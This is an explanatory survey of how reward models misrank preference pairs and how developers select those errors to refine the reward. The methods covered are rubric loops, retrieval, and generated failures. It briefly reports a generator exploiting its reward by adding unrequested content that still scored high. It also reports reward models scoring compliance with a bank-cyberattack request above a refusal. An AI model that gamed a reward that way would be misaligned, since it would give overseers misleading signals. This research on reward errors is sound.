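# Mining preference pairs that a reward model misranks, and scheduling which errors to sample

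## Preference pairs, reward models and margins

A reward model scores the outputs of a generative model, such as a chatbot's answers or an image generator's pictures, and a good one gives higher scores to the outputs that people prefer. Developers check reward models against preference pairs, each of which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label recording which one people preferred. Every reward model misranks some pairs, and developers can use these errors to improve it, but some errors are more useful than others. In many, the two scores are close. In others, the model scores the rejected output much higher, and a fair number of errors come from mistaken labels. Developers therefore have to decide which errors to sample first, in what proportions, and when to stop sampling a pair. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest published procedure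 for this, designed for a reward that scores generated images against written criteria.

### Collecting pairs and using the scores

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected text preferences in a typical way for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Two different language models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently rated which answer was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and averaged them into a label, discarding the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. For the image preferences in *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and admitted only annotators who got at least 16 of 20 test pairs right.

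The main reason to ask for comparisons instead of ratings is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings matched better when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings) than when they came from ratings (0.697). However, a comparison doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad.

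Developers use the resulting scores to rank candidate outputs and keep the best, to filter training data, and to evaluate generators automatically. The scores also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where errors do the most damage because training shifts the generator towards whatever scores highly. Kao and colleagues trained an image generator for 500 steps against the HPSv3 reward model, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the image still scored high.

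### The Bradley-Terry model

Most trained reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Pairs within a prompt therefore do not fix the absolute level of the scores, and high scores on different prompts may not be comparable.

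The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred image in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 2.0, the difference is −0.8, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. If training swaps the two scores, the difference becomes +0.8, the probability rises to 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.37.

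The slope of this loss determines how strongly each pair affects the scores during training. Its size equals one minus the probability given to the human choice, so for the pair above it is 0.69 before the swap and 0.31 after it. At a score difference of +5 it is only 0.007, while at −5 it is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. Bradley-Terry training therefore already gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, even without a selector. The weight is just as large when the model disagrees with the label because the label is wrong.

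### Margins and misranking

The margin of a pair is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. When the margin is negative, the model misranks the pair. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and it ignores how large the margins are. Two invented models on the same two pairs show how much that can hide:

| | Margin, pair 1 | Margin, pair 2 | Accuracy | Mean loss |
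|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1.0 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Model B | +1.0 | −5.0 | 50% | 2.66 |

Model A ranks the pair wrongly but gives the two outputs close to even odds, and almost any adjustment could reverse the error. Model B gives odds of roughly 150 to 1 against the output that people chose.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard Bradley-Terry model with one that also learns from how strongly annotators preferred an answer. On the same benchmark, the standard model made 433 errors and the other made 282. The average size of an error fell much more sharply, from 3.827 to 0.501, and the standard model's worst errors had margins as large as 20. Some of that drop may reflect a difference in scale, because the second model's training includes a penalty that holds down its learned thresholds, and the scores tend to shrink with them.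 Margins can be compared safely within one model, but comparing them across models requires a common scale.

### Rewards built from rubrics

Some reward models use a separate judge model instead of a network trained to output one number. The judge checks each output against a list of rubrics, which are written criteria such as "every object in the prompt is visible", and the reward is a weighted sum of the rubric scores. Kao and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, as the judge. The score on each rubric is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer "yes".

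The margin is still the preferred image's reward minus the rejected image's, but unlike the margin from a single trained score, it can be split into one contribution per rubric. Suppose a rubric for whether the requested objects are present has weight 1.5, and a rubric for sharp detail has weight 2.0. The preferred image scores 0.9 on objects and 0.4 on detail, while the rejected image scores 0.5 and 0.8. Objects contribute 1.5 × 0.4 = +0.6 to the margin, and detail contributes 2.0 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The total is −0.2, so the reward misranks the pair because of the weight on sharp detail.

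Rubric weights can be learned from the preference pairs. Kao and colleagues fit them by logistic regression on differences in rubric scores, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, and apply one set of rubrics to every prompt. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write new rubrics and weights for each prompt. Its weights sum to 1 and each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, so margins always fall between −4 and 4. A cutoff for "large" errors chosen for one system therefore can't be reused in another.

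### Three meanings of "hard"

Researchers call a pair hard when the model misranks it, when the model's two scores nearly tie, or when the two outputs are about equally good. These conditions overlap, but mixing them up leads to bad selectors. Misranking and near-tied scores depend on the current model and can change whenever it does, whereas training the model doesn't change how close the outputs are in quality. From here on, a hard pair is one that the current model misranks or barely ranks correctly, and a close pair is one whose outputs differ little in true quality.

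A pair can be hard for a reward model even when its two outputs differ greatly in quality. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a public set of dialogue preferences and averaged the margins. In one pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies only ask what kind the user has in mind. The average margin is 0.0027, and the pair is both hard and close in quality. In another, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the label favours a reply that only calls the question a tough one over a full paragraph of sensible advice. The average margin is −5.86, so the models misrank the pair relative to its label, but the replies are far from equal and the obvious explanation is a bad label. A model can also give equal scores to outputs that a person easily tells apart. If one of two images shows five apples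 instead of six, a person sees the error at once, while a model that cannot count scores both images the same.

Near-tied scores carry some information about how close two outputs are. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, compares an automated judge with human annotators who preferred one output over the other. The judge agreed with them 46.7% of the time when its two scores were less than two points apart, 58.2% between two and five points, and 87.0% beyond ten. The 46.7% could mean that those pairs are close and the human choices are nearly arbitrary, or that people see a difference the judge misses. Only several human labels on the same pair can distinguish these explanations. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that annotators comparing images agree less when the two generators are of similar quality, as one would expect for close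 pairs.

### Label noise

Label noise means preference labels that are mistaken, or that other annotators would not repeat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates annotators' errors from real ambiguity, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. What to do with a pair depends on which of the two is present, but a selector cannot distinguish them using only scores and one label.

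Agreement between annotators can be low. In *ReFigBench*, independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them had judged. Some disagreements are about whether a pair is tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a study of text judges, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side in 63% of the disagreements between human annotators, and people who both picked a side agreed fairly well. Better annotators improve agreement, but only to a point. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their images, against 59.9% for an earlier dataset, and even professional artists reached only 80% on a set of 600 pairs.

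Many published agreement figures are calculated after the data has been cleaned, so they are a poor guide to how often a new annotator would repeat a raw label. A common measure is weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 for two text datasets with the dissenting labels still included. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.843 after removing outlying labels and high-disagreement pairs, and 0.878 after removing ties as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890, also after filtering.

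A rough calculation shows why label noise keeps a reward model's error list from ever becoming empty. Suppose every annotator picks the better output with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers, which puts q at about 0.84. A perfect reward model, tested against single labels from such annotators, would still appear to misrank about 16% of the pairs. This figure is only an average, because the noise is greater on close pairs.

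Estimates of label noise vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic label checker on five datasets and flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the samples. Such checkers flag labels that a model's predictions make implausible, so a flagged sample is much like a misranked pair and may just as well be the model's error. Human relabelling gives firmer evidence. Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel an image benchmark and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. Every model they tested scored higher on the remaining pairs, and their own larger model rose from 74.1% to 84.5%. The filter also removes close pairs, so wrong labels don't explain the whole ten-point gain, but it does suggest that a good part of that model's apparent error came from contested data.

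Mining a reward model's largest errors seems likely to turn up many bad labels along with the model's worst failures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted validation pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. However, GPT-4 also makes mistakes and may share some of the reward models' biases.

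### Where hard-example mining comes from

Hard-example mining, which means finding the cases a model gets wrong and training on those, spread through computer vision in the 2010s. An object detector examines many candidate regions in each image, nearly all of them plain background. Training on every region equally wastes effort on cases the detector already handles, so researchers began selecting the regions with the highest loss. Face recognition had a similar problem. Its networks often learned from triplets: a photo, another photo of the same person, and a photo of a different person. Most random triplets are easy, so developers searched for photos of other people that the network placed too close to the first photo.

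In preference data, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected output has much the same shape as a triplet, and Kao and colleagues call their version hard-pair mining. Preference labels are less reliable, though. Whether two photos show the same person has a right answer that a careful annotator can usually find, but annotators often disagree about which of two pictures is better. A selector that simply picks the pairs with the highest loss will therefore collect bad labels along with real failures.

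## What misranked pairs are used for in a refinement round

Which errors are worth selecting depends on how the developer will use them. A refinement round is one cycle of scoring the pairs, selecting some of the errors, changing the reward model and scoring the pairs again. Published systems differ most in how they change the reward model. Kao and colleagues use a second model to write new rubrics based on the selected pairs. Other teams treat an error as a sign of a gap in the training data, and fill the gap by finding similar pairs in a large pool or by generating new examples that the reward model gets wrong.

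### Writing new rubrics

Kao and colleagues need only 256 preference pairs from a large image dataset. They cluster the prompts so that the pairs cover varied subjects, and they favour pairs to which another reward model gives a large margin, which probably removes many close pairs before the loop begins. They then use Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model from Google, to explain why people preferred the winning image in each pair. Two further prompts turn these explanations into short rules and merge the duplicates to produce the first set of rubrics.

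Each round has six steps:

1. A smaller judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives every image its probability of "yes" on every rubric, one rubric at a time.
2. A logistic regression fits one weight per rubric to the human labels, and the loop keeps up to 20 rubrics with the largest positive weights.
3. The weighted rubrics rank a separate set of validation pairs. If their accuracy is the best so far, the loop stores them.
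4. A selector picks 16 of the training pairs that the weighted rubrics misrank.
5. Gemini diagnoses what the rubrics missed on each selected pair and writes new ones.
6. The new rubrics join the retained ones, and the next round scores the enlarged set.

The loop runs for 10 rounds and returns the stored set. The last round stops after validation, so the selector runs nine times.

One set of rubrics can serve every prompt because the judge is told to answer "yes" when a rubric mentions something the prompt didn't ask for. Both images then score close to 1 on that rubric, so it adds almost nothing to the margin.

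The regression in step 2 chooses the weights w that minimize

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log σ(zᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Δsᵢⱼ).

Here i runs over the pairs and j over the rubrics. Δsᵢⱼ is the first image's score on rubric j minus the second's, and zᵢ is +1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The first sum is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss. Kao and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. Minimizing that version would push the weights towards misranking every pair, because log σ falls without limit as a margin becomes more negative. The standard solver they use minimizes the form given above.

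This objective implies a simple test for a new rubric. The rubric gets a positive weight only if

Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ Δsᵢⱼ > λ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the best fit without the new rubric gives to the human choice on pair i. The published settings correspond to λ = 1. A single pair always contributes less than 1 to the sum, so a rubric that helps only with the pair that prompted it gets no weight. Suppose the preferred image scores 0.6 higher on the new rubric, and the current fit gives the human choice a probability of 0.4. That pair contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Three such pairs are enough, provided that no others pull the opposite way. The test gives some protection against bad labels, since a rubric that Gemini invents to justify one mistaken label will usually find little support elsewhere in the data.

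The loop discards rubrics with negative weights because they would lower an image's reward for meeting a criterion. It does this after fitting the weights, and the published algorithm doesn't refit those that remain. The remaining weights were fitted together with the discarded ones, so some pairs may be misranked only because rubrics were discarded. A similar loop can avoid this by refitting with only positive weights allowed before it looks for errors.

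The regression has already fitted the weights to the same 256 pairs, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reweighting can't fix without fitting other pairs worse. This makes them reasonable places to look for a missing criterion. The selector takes a mixture of error types that changes from round to round and limits how often it reselects the same pair.

For each selected pair, Gemini receives the prompt, both images, the human choice and the current rubrics. It is told that the rubrics may be too generic or too lenient, and is asked to identify what they fail to capture without writing new rules yet. A second call then extracts rules from this diagnosis, and may return an empty list if it finds none. Separating the calls makes Gemini explain the particular failure before it writes general rules.

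A new rubric could correct the ranking of the image pair in the earlier example. The preferred image gained 0.6 on objects and lost 0.8 on sharp detail, for a margin of −0.2. Suppose the prompt asked for six apples and the rejected image shows five. Gemini might propose a rubric for showing the exact number requested. If the preferred image scores 0.9 on it, the rejected image scores 0.2, and the regression gives it a weight of 1.0, the rubric adds 0.7 to the margin. With the other weights unchanged, the margin rises to +0.5.

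The new rubric helps only if the judge can count the apples. Gemini is a stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter judge, so it may correctly name a cause that the judge can't detect. Both images then get similar scores on the rubric, so the regression drops it and the pair stays misranked.

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the best rubric set for the HPSv3 data came from round 3 and the best set for the PickScore data from round 6, so errors selected after those rounds had no effect on the final rewards. In the published HPSv3 set, the heaviest rubric, at 1.52, concerns realistic lighting and colour. Another, at 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of accurate object counts when the image looks much better overall. A third nearly contradicts this by requiring that an image not leave out requested objects to look more appealing, but its weight is only 0.02. Several rubrics describe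 trade-offs of this kind, which are hard for a judge to check when it sees one image at a time. They read like explanations of particular pairs that the second call turned into general rules.

Refinement takes 2 to 4 hours on four A6000 graphics cards. About 180,000 judge calls for the training pairs take 1.5 to 3 hours of that. Scoring the validation pairs and calling Gemini take 15 to 30 minutes each, and the ten regressions take less than a minute in total. Over ten rounds and 512 images, 180,000 calls come to about 35 rubrics per round. Since 20 of those are usually carried over, each selected pair seems to yield about one new rubric.

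Finding the errors costs almost nothing, because the regression needs the scores anyway. Acting on them costs more, because every new rubric needs 512 judge calls on the training images, whether or not it is kept after the next fit. A loop that diagnosed every misranked pair would therefore be much slower. The finished reward is also expensive to use, at 20 judge calls per image. Kao and colleagues estimate that a reinforcement learning run with 40,000 images would take 800,000 calls, over four times as many as scoring the training pairs took.

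### Retrieving similar data

A trained reward model has no list of criteria to extend, so developers usually correct it with more examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the model's errors to decide which examples to label in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million text preference pairs from public datasets. Most of the pairs had answers written by language models and labels of uneven quality. They trained a series of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from these pairs.

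The first stage covers about a million pairs in eight iterations. People verify the labels of a "gold" set with the help of search engines and language models, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while language models label a larger "silver" set. In each iteration, the team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold ones, so each error comes from a pair outside the training set whose label a person has checked. The rubric loop instead uses the same 256 pairs for both fitting and mining, and nobody rechecks their labels.

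Before the search, language models describe each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer should contain. The retrieval step turns the conversation and this description into a vector, and looks for the nearest pairs in the unverified pool. The number it takes depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the verified choice:

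- if p ≤ 0.5, it retrieves 8 pairs;
- if p > 0.5, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up.

| Probability of the human choice | Margin | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 8 |
| 0.49 | −0.04 | 8 |
| 0.6 | +0.41 | 4 |
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 1 |

Every error gets 8 pairs, whether the model barely misranks the pair or gives odds of 99 to 1 against the human choice. The number varies only among correctly ranked pairs, where it falls from 4 to 1 as the model becomes more confident. The number halves from 8 to 4 when the model's probability for the human choice passes 0.5.

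Pairs retrieved for correctly ranked gold pairs can take up a large part of the labelling budget. If the model misranks 25 of 100 gold pairs, the rule retrieves 200 pairs for the errors and between 75 and 300 for the other 75, before removing duplicates. This keeps some ordinary data, which may be useful, but a developer who wants to concentrate on failures should count the pairs retrieved for both groups.

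The retrieved pairs resemble the misranked pair in topic and in what a good answer requires, but something else may have caused the error. If a model misranks a pair about programming because it favours the longer answer, the search will return other programming questions, and in many of them the longer answer may be better. Those pairs could reinforce the bias. A developer who already suspects a cause such as length could search for it directly.

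Once the retrieval step has chosen the pairs, a second search adds up to eight similar gold pairs to the labelling prompt as examples. Several language models then vote on the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues tested this part of the process in the first iteration. Labelling by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Adding similar gold examples to the prompts raised it by another 0.9, and human curation raised it by 2.3 over the starting model.

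The gain also depended on how the human annotators worked. From a starting score of 71.0, their annotations added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also saw the descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and language models.

The differences grew over the eight iterations. The average score reached 72.2 with the original labels, 74.2 with filtering by the reward model and language models without human guidance, and 79.0 with human-guided filtering. Reversing the labels that the human-guided process rejected and adding those pairs back raised it to 83.0.

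These ablations strongly support careful labelling, but they don't show that choosing pairs near the model's errors helps. The first-iteration comparison used a random sample from the pool for every labelling method, and the eight-iteration comparison applied different filters to the same accumulated data. Liu and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would use the same labelling budget for pairs near errors and for random pairs. They also don't compare the flat rule with one that retrieves more pairs for larger errors.

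In the second stage, which covers the tens of millions of remaining pairs, the team uses disagreement with the model in almost the opposite way. Two consistency filters sort the pairs:

- The best reward model from the first stage checks each label. If it gives the labelled choice a probability above 0.5, the pair needs no new label. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again with gold examples in the prompt.
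- A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also checks the original label. The filter keeps a pair if this model agrees with the label and either the language models or the best reward model agrees as well.

In the first stage, a person has verified the label, so a misranked pair counts as evidence against the reward model and leads to more training data like it. Labels in the second stage are unverified, so a negative margin there counts as evidence against the label, and the pair is relabelled or removed.

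Filtering by agreement could preserve the models' own mistakes. Liu and colleagues had people check samples, and the checkers agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those that they reversed. With two older reward models, the checkers agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones, so the filter's accuracy depends on the models used. Filtering with the newer models left about 26 million pairs. An experimental 8-billion-parameter model that also trained on reversed pairs from the other 14 million averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 when trained without them.

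### Generating new failures

A pool of existing pairs may contain few examples of a particular weakness. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), generates such examples by searching for new versions of an answer that still deserve its label but get the wrong score. A new good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer counts if it scores above the original preferred one.

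To produce a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model that tends to write preferred answers. This model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step, the method takes the five most probable next tokens and chooses the token t that minimizes

r(x, y + t) − α log π(t | x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far, r is the reward model's score, and π is the language model's probability for the token. α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. Limiting the choice to probable tokens should keep the answer good, while the reward term lowers its score. The 2025 text has a plus sign before α, which would favour improbable tokens, but a workshop version by Pathmanathan and Huang has the minus sign.

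To generate bad answers that score highly, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more of these failures but made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang used five.

In one example, the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. Both original answers comply, and the reward model scores them 3.28 and 2.08. The generated answer refuses, in badly spelled text with erratic capitals, and scores −1.21. The reward model has evidently learned to depend on surface features of the text, although some annotators might also rate the refusal lower for its spelling.

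REFORM starts its search from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang choose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, and so the largest positive margins, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The labels on these pairs are also probably right, which matters because REFORM copies the original label onto its new answers. In the relabelling experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the new labels agreed with the originals most often for pairs with large positive margins.

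After generation, a filter is supposed to keep only answers that reverse the ranking. Each answer it keeps is paired with an original answer, and the method retrains the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the other from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10%, or two new pairs for every pair in the 5% that the method started from. Either nearly every generated answer reversed a ranking, or these are the numbers before filtering.

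The team tested robustness by making preferred answers wordier, capitalizing or misspelling harmful words, and repeating harmful phrases. They measured how much each change reduced the reward model's accuracy. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45% across two reward models, although the 2025 results include a slight loss for capitalization.

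Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test used only 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the method makes the model more resistant to altered text but no better at ordinary comparisons.

Retraining on all the data was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the existing reward model further on only the generated failures, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32%. The generated failures are unusual text by design, so a model trained further only on them can lose accuracy on normal answers.

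Searching with the reward model itself also uncovered weaknesses that developers might not think to test. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search exploited problems with multilingual text in a reward model built from Qwen 2.5, which it didn't find in the Mistral model. Methods that altered answers at random, or according to a list of attributes, found misscored bad answers but were poor at finding misscored good ones. REFORM does not explain the failures it finds, so anyone who wants to know the cause has to study the examples afterwards.

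### What a selected pair has to offer

For writing rubrics, a pair needs to be misranked for a reason that the diagnosing model can state and the judge can check. That reason also has to recur in enough other pairs to receive a weight. The two near-identical replies about a running routine are a poor choice because there is almost no difference to name, yet the prompt still requires an explanation.

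Retrieval can use an error that nobody can explain, as long as the pool contains similar data. Retrieval always returns the nearest pairs, even if they aren't very similar to the error. A selector that picks errors for retrieval should therefore require the retrieved pairs to meet a minimum similarity, or the labelling budget will be spent on unrelated examples.

Generating failures depends on a trustworthy label more than the other uses do. For example, the label on the pair about how to study efficiently looks wrong. In the rubric loop, Gemini would probably produce a false reason for the choice, but the regression would drop the resulting rubric unless other pairs supported it. In the retrieval system, a human check should catch the wrong label, and even if it didn't, the eight retrieved pairs would still get their own labels. A generator that started from this pair would copy the mistake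 onto every new answer. Large errors are therefore the riskiest starting points for generation unless someone has verified their labels.

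## Finding misranked pairs and sorting them by margin

A selector starts by testing every pair for misranking. For a rubric reward, the margin is the weighted sum of the differences in rubric scores, preferred image minus rejected, and the reward misranks the pair if

Σⱼ wⱼ Δsⱼ < 0.

Kao and colleagues state this test for pairs in which people preferred the first image. Datasets often store the two images in arbitrary order with a label of +1 or −1, so the selector has to multiply the sum by the label first. Otherwise it gets every pair labeled −1 backwards and sends correctly ranked pairs to be diagnosed. A quick check is to compare the share of pairs the selector flags with the reward's error rate on the same data.

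A strict test also misses ties, which can be very common. Without rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter judge gave the preferred image a higher score on only 26.5% of the pairs in MMRB2, a benchmark of expert image preferences. Counting each tie as half a success raises the figure to 58.0%, so the judge tied on 63% of the pairs. Exact ties are rare when rubric scores are probabilities, but a judge that only answers yes or no produces many. A selector for that kind of reward should include pairs with margins at or below zero.

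### Training pairs or held-out pairs

Kao and colleagues can reasonably look for errors in their training pairs, because about 35 weights can't fit 256 varied labels perfectly. The final reward ranks 63.9% of the HPSv3 test pairs correctly. Even if it ranked 75% of the training pairs correctly, it would still misrank 64 of them, four times as many as the selector takes in a round.

A large network can memorize its training pairs, including those with wrong labels. The memorized pairs then have positive margins and drop off the list of errors, although the model may still misrank similar pairs it hasn't seen. *ToolRM* (2025) describes a related failure in an early reward model for tool use, which learned to copy the distribution of scores in its training set and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

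Held-out pairs give a more reliable list of misranked pairs. *UniRank* (2026), a system that reorders search results containing text and images, looks for its ranker's mistakes in held-out data, picking cases where irrelevant results ranked near the top. Liu and colleagues similarly test each reward model on human-verified pairs outside its training set. The drawback is that held-out pairs are unavailable for training, and those a selector has mined can't serve as a clean test either.

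Cross-fitting avoids some of this waste. The developer divides the pairs into, say, five groups, trains on four and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been scored by a model that didn't train on it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-way split of this kind to audit reward models, so that a defect isn't confirmed on the same data used to find it.

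Using five groups requires five training runs for a network, but only five regressions of less than a second each for the rubric loop. Refitting the weights isn't quite enough, though, because Gemini wrote many of the rubrics to explain particular training pairs, and those pairs still have an advantage. To remove it, the developer would have to score each group with rubrics written only from the other groups.

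### Thin margins and rescoring

A selector can also include pairs that the reward ranks correctly by a small margin. The reward barely separates the two outputs whether the margin is +0.01 or −0.01, but a cutoff at zero selects only the pair at −0.01. Small changes in the weights can then move a pair on and off the list from round to round.

Pairs that the reward ranks correctly by a thin margin are most useful when errors are scarce, as they are on the training pairs of a large network. A loop that takes 16 pairs from 64 or more errors needs them less. They also fit badly with the prompt that Kao and colleagues use to have Gemini identify the blind spot behind a ranking failure. Given a correctly ranked pair, Gemini may describe a failure that didn't happen.

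The selector needs new margins in every round, whatever the cutoff. In the earlier example, a new rubric for exact counts corrected the pair with six apples, but a list from the previous round would still include that pair, and the loop would diagnose it again. The old list would also omit any pairs whose margins had just fallen below zero under the new weights.

A rubric loop can reuse the judge's scores on rubrics it retains between rounds. The judge runs at temperature zero, which makes its answers largely repeatable, so these scores should stay the same and only the weights change. The published algorithm instead recomputes the scores for every rubric in each round. Storing the scores of 20 retained rubrics for 512 images would save about 92,000 of the 180,000 judge calls over nine rounds. A trained network's scores can't be reused this way, because training can change all of them.

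### Support Vector Rubrics

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately include pairs with thin margins. They named it after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it or on the wrong side of it. By analogy, they expect the most useful rubrics to come from pairs that the current reward barely separates or misranks.

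They start with about 36,600 text preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and set aside 5% for development. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, proposes two to six rubrics that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. Merging similar rubrics leaves a bank of about 1,000.

The same language model judges the two answers side by side on each rubric. It marks each answer as a pass or a fail and also picks the better one. The difference between the two marks contributes −1, 0 or +1, and the choice adds or subtracts 0.25, so the result dⱼ for rubric j lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The margin is

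F = Σⱼ αⱼ(x) wⱼ dⱼ.

The weight wⱼ is the same for every prompt and can't be negative. The factor αⱼ(x) measures how relevant the rubric is to prompt x, and a small network computes it from the words in the prompt. These factors add up to 1, and most are exactly zero, so a rubric about code has no effect on a question about travel.

Training has three rounds. A full round goes as follows:

1. The method fits the weights and the small network to the preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty for relying on near-duplicate rubrics.
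2. It removes near-duplicates from the bank, along with rubrics that have low weights, rarely apply and cover few hard pairs.
3. It selects pairs with F ≤ 0.2, which Sun and colleagues call support pairs.
4. For each support pair, the language model writes a near-miss, an answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. The method compares it with the original rejected answer and any other answers in the dataset, and keeps the one with the smallest margin.
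5. The language model proposes more rubrics from the support pairs and the near-misses, which also join the training data for the next round.

The last round stops after step 2, so the selection happens only twice.

A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for the human choice, so the support pairs range from confident errors to pairs that the model barely ranks correctly. The method doesn't sort them further. The settings cap support pairs at 1,024 a round, or about 3% of the training pairs. If more qualify, anyone copying the method has to decide which to keep. Taking the pairs with the lowest margins first would bring in the most wrong labels.

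The method searches the reward model's own training pairs, so their margins can be inflated. The gap between the average margins on training and development pairs shrank from 0.144 to 0.039 over the three rounds. The initial gap is large relative to the threshold of 0.2 and could keep many hard pairs off the list.

Sun and colleagues test the result on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because surface features often mislead judges. Their rubrics reach 82.8% accuracy. The same judge gets 59.0% with rubrics that it writes for itself and 83.1% with rubrics written by people for each prompt. They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

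| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8% |
| New rubrics from every pair, not just support pairs | 77.6% |
| No near-misses | 79.0% |
| Rubrics that describe a good answer instead of contrasting two | 73.5% |
| Equal weights for the chosen rubrics | 64.3% |

Dropping the selection lowers the score by 5.2 points, or about 60 test pairs. That is roughly three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. This is good evidence that writing new rubrics from every pair is worse than writing them from low-margin pairs.

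The ablation is weaker evidence that low margins made the difference, because the two versions differ in the number of pairs as well as the kind. Every pair produces new candidate rubrics, and with tens of thousands of pairs, the useful ones may get lost among generic ones when the method merges and prunes the bank. A random sample of the same size as the support set might have avoided much of the loss, but Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't test misranked pairs separately from correctly ranked pairs with small margins, so a developer can't use the ablation to choose between a cutoff of 0 and one of 0.2.

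The benefit is much smaller on ordinary pairs. Across three general reward benchmarks, the method averages 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without rubrics. Selecting by margin also can't find errors that the dataset doesn't contain. HelpSteer3 has few pairs about refusing harmful requests, and only 33 of the final 1,024 rubrics concern safety. On the safety part of one benchmark, the method scores 82.8%, below the judge's 91.4% without rubrics.

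### Three types of error

A single list of support pairs gives no reason to treat a near-tie differently from a serious error. Kao and colleagues sort the misranked pairs into three types before choosing among them:

| Type | Published cutoff | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Small-margin error | Absolute margin below the 30th percentile | A subtle distinction that the rubrics miss |
| Large-margin error | The remaining absolute margins | A criterion that is missing or wrong |
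| High-reward error | Both images score highly, using the 0.7 quantile of reward | Criteria too coarse to separate good images |

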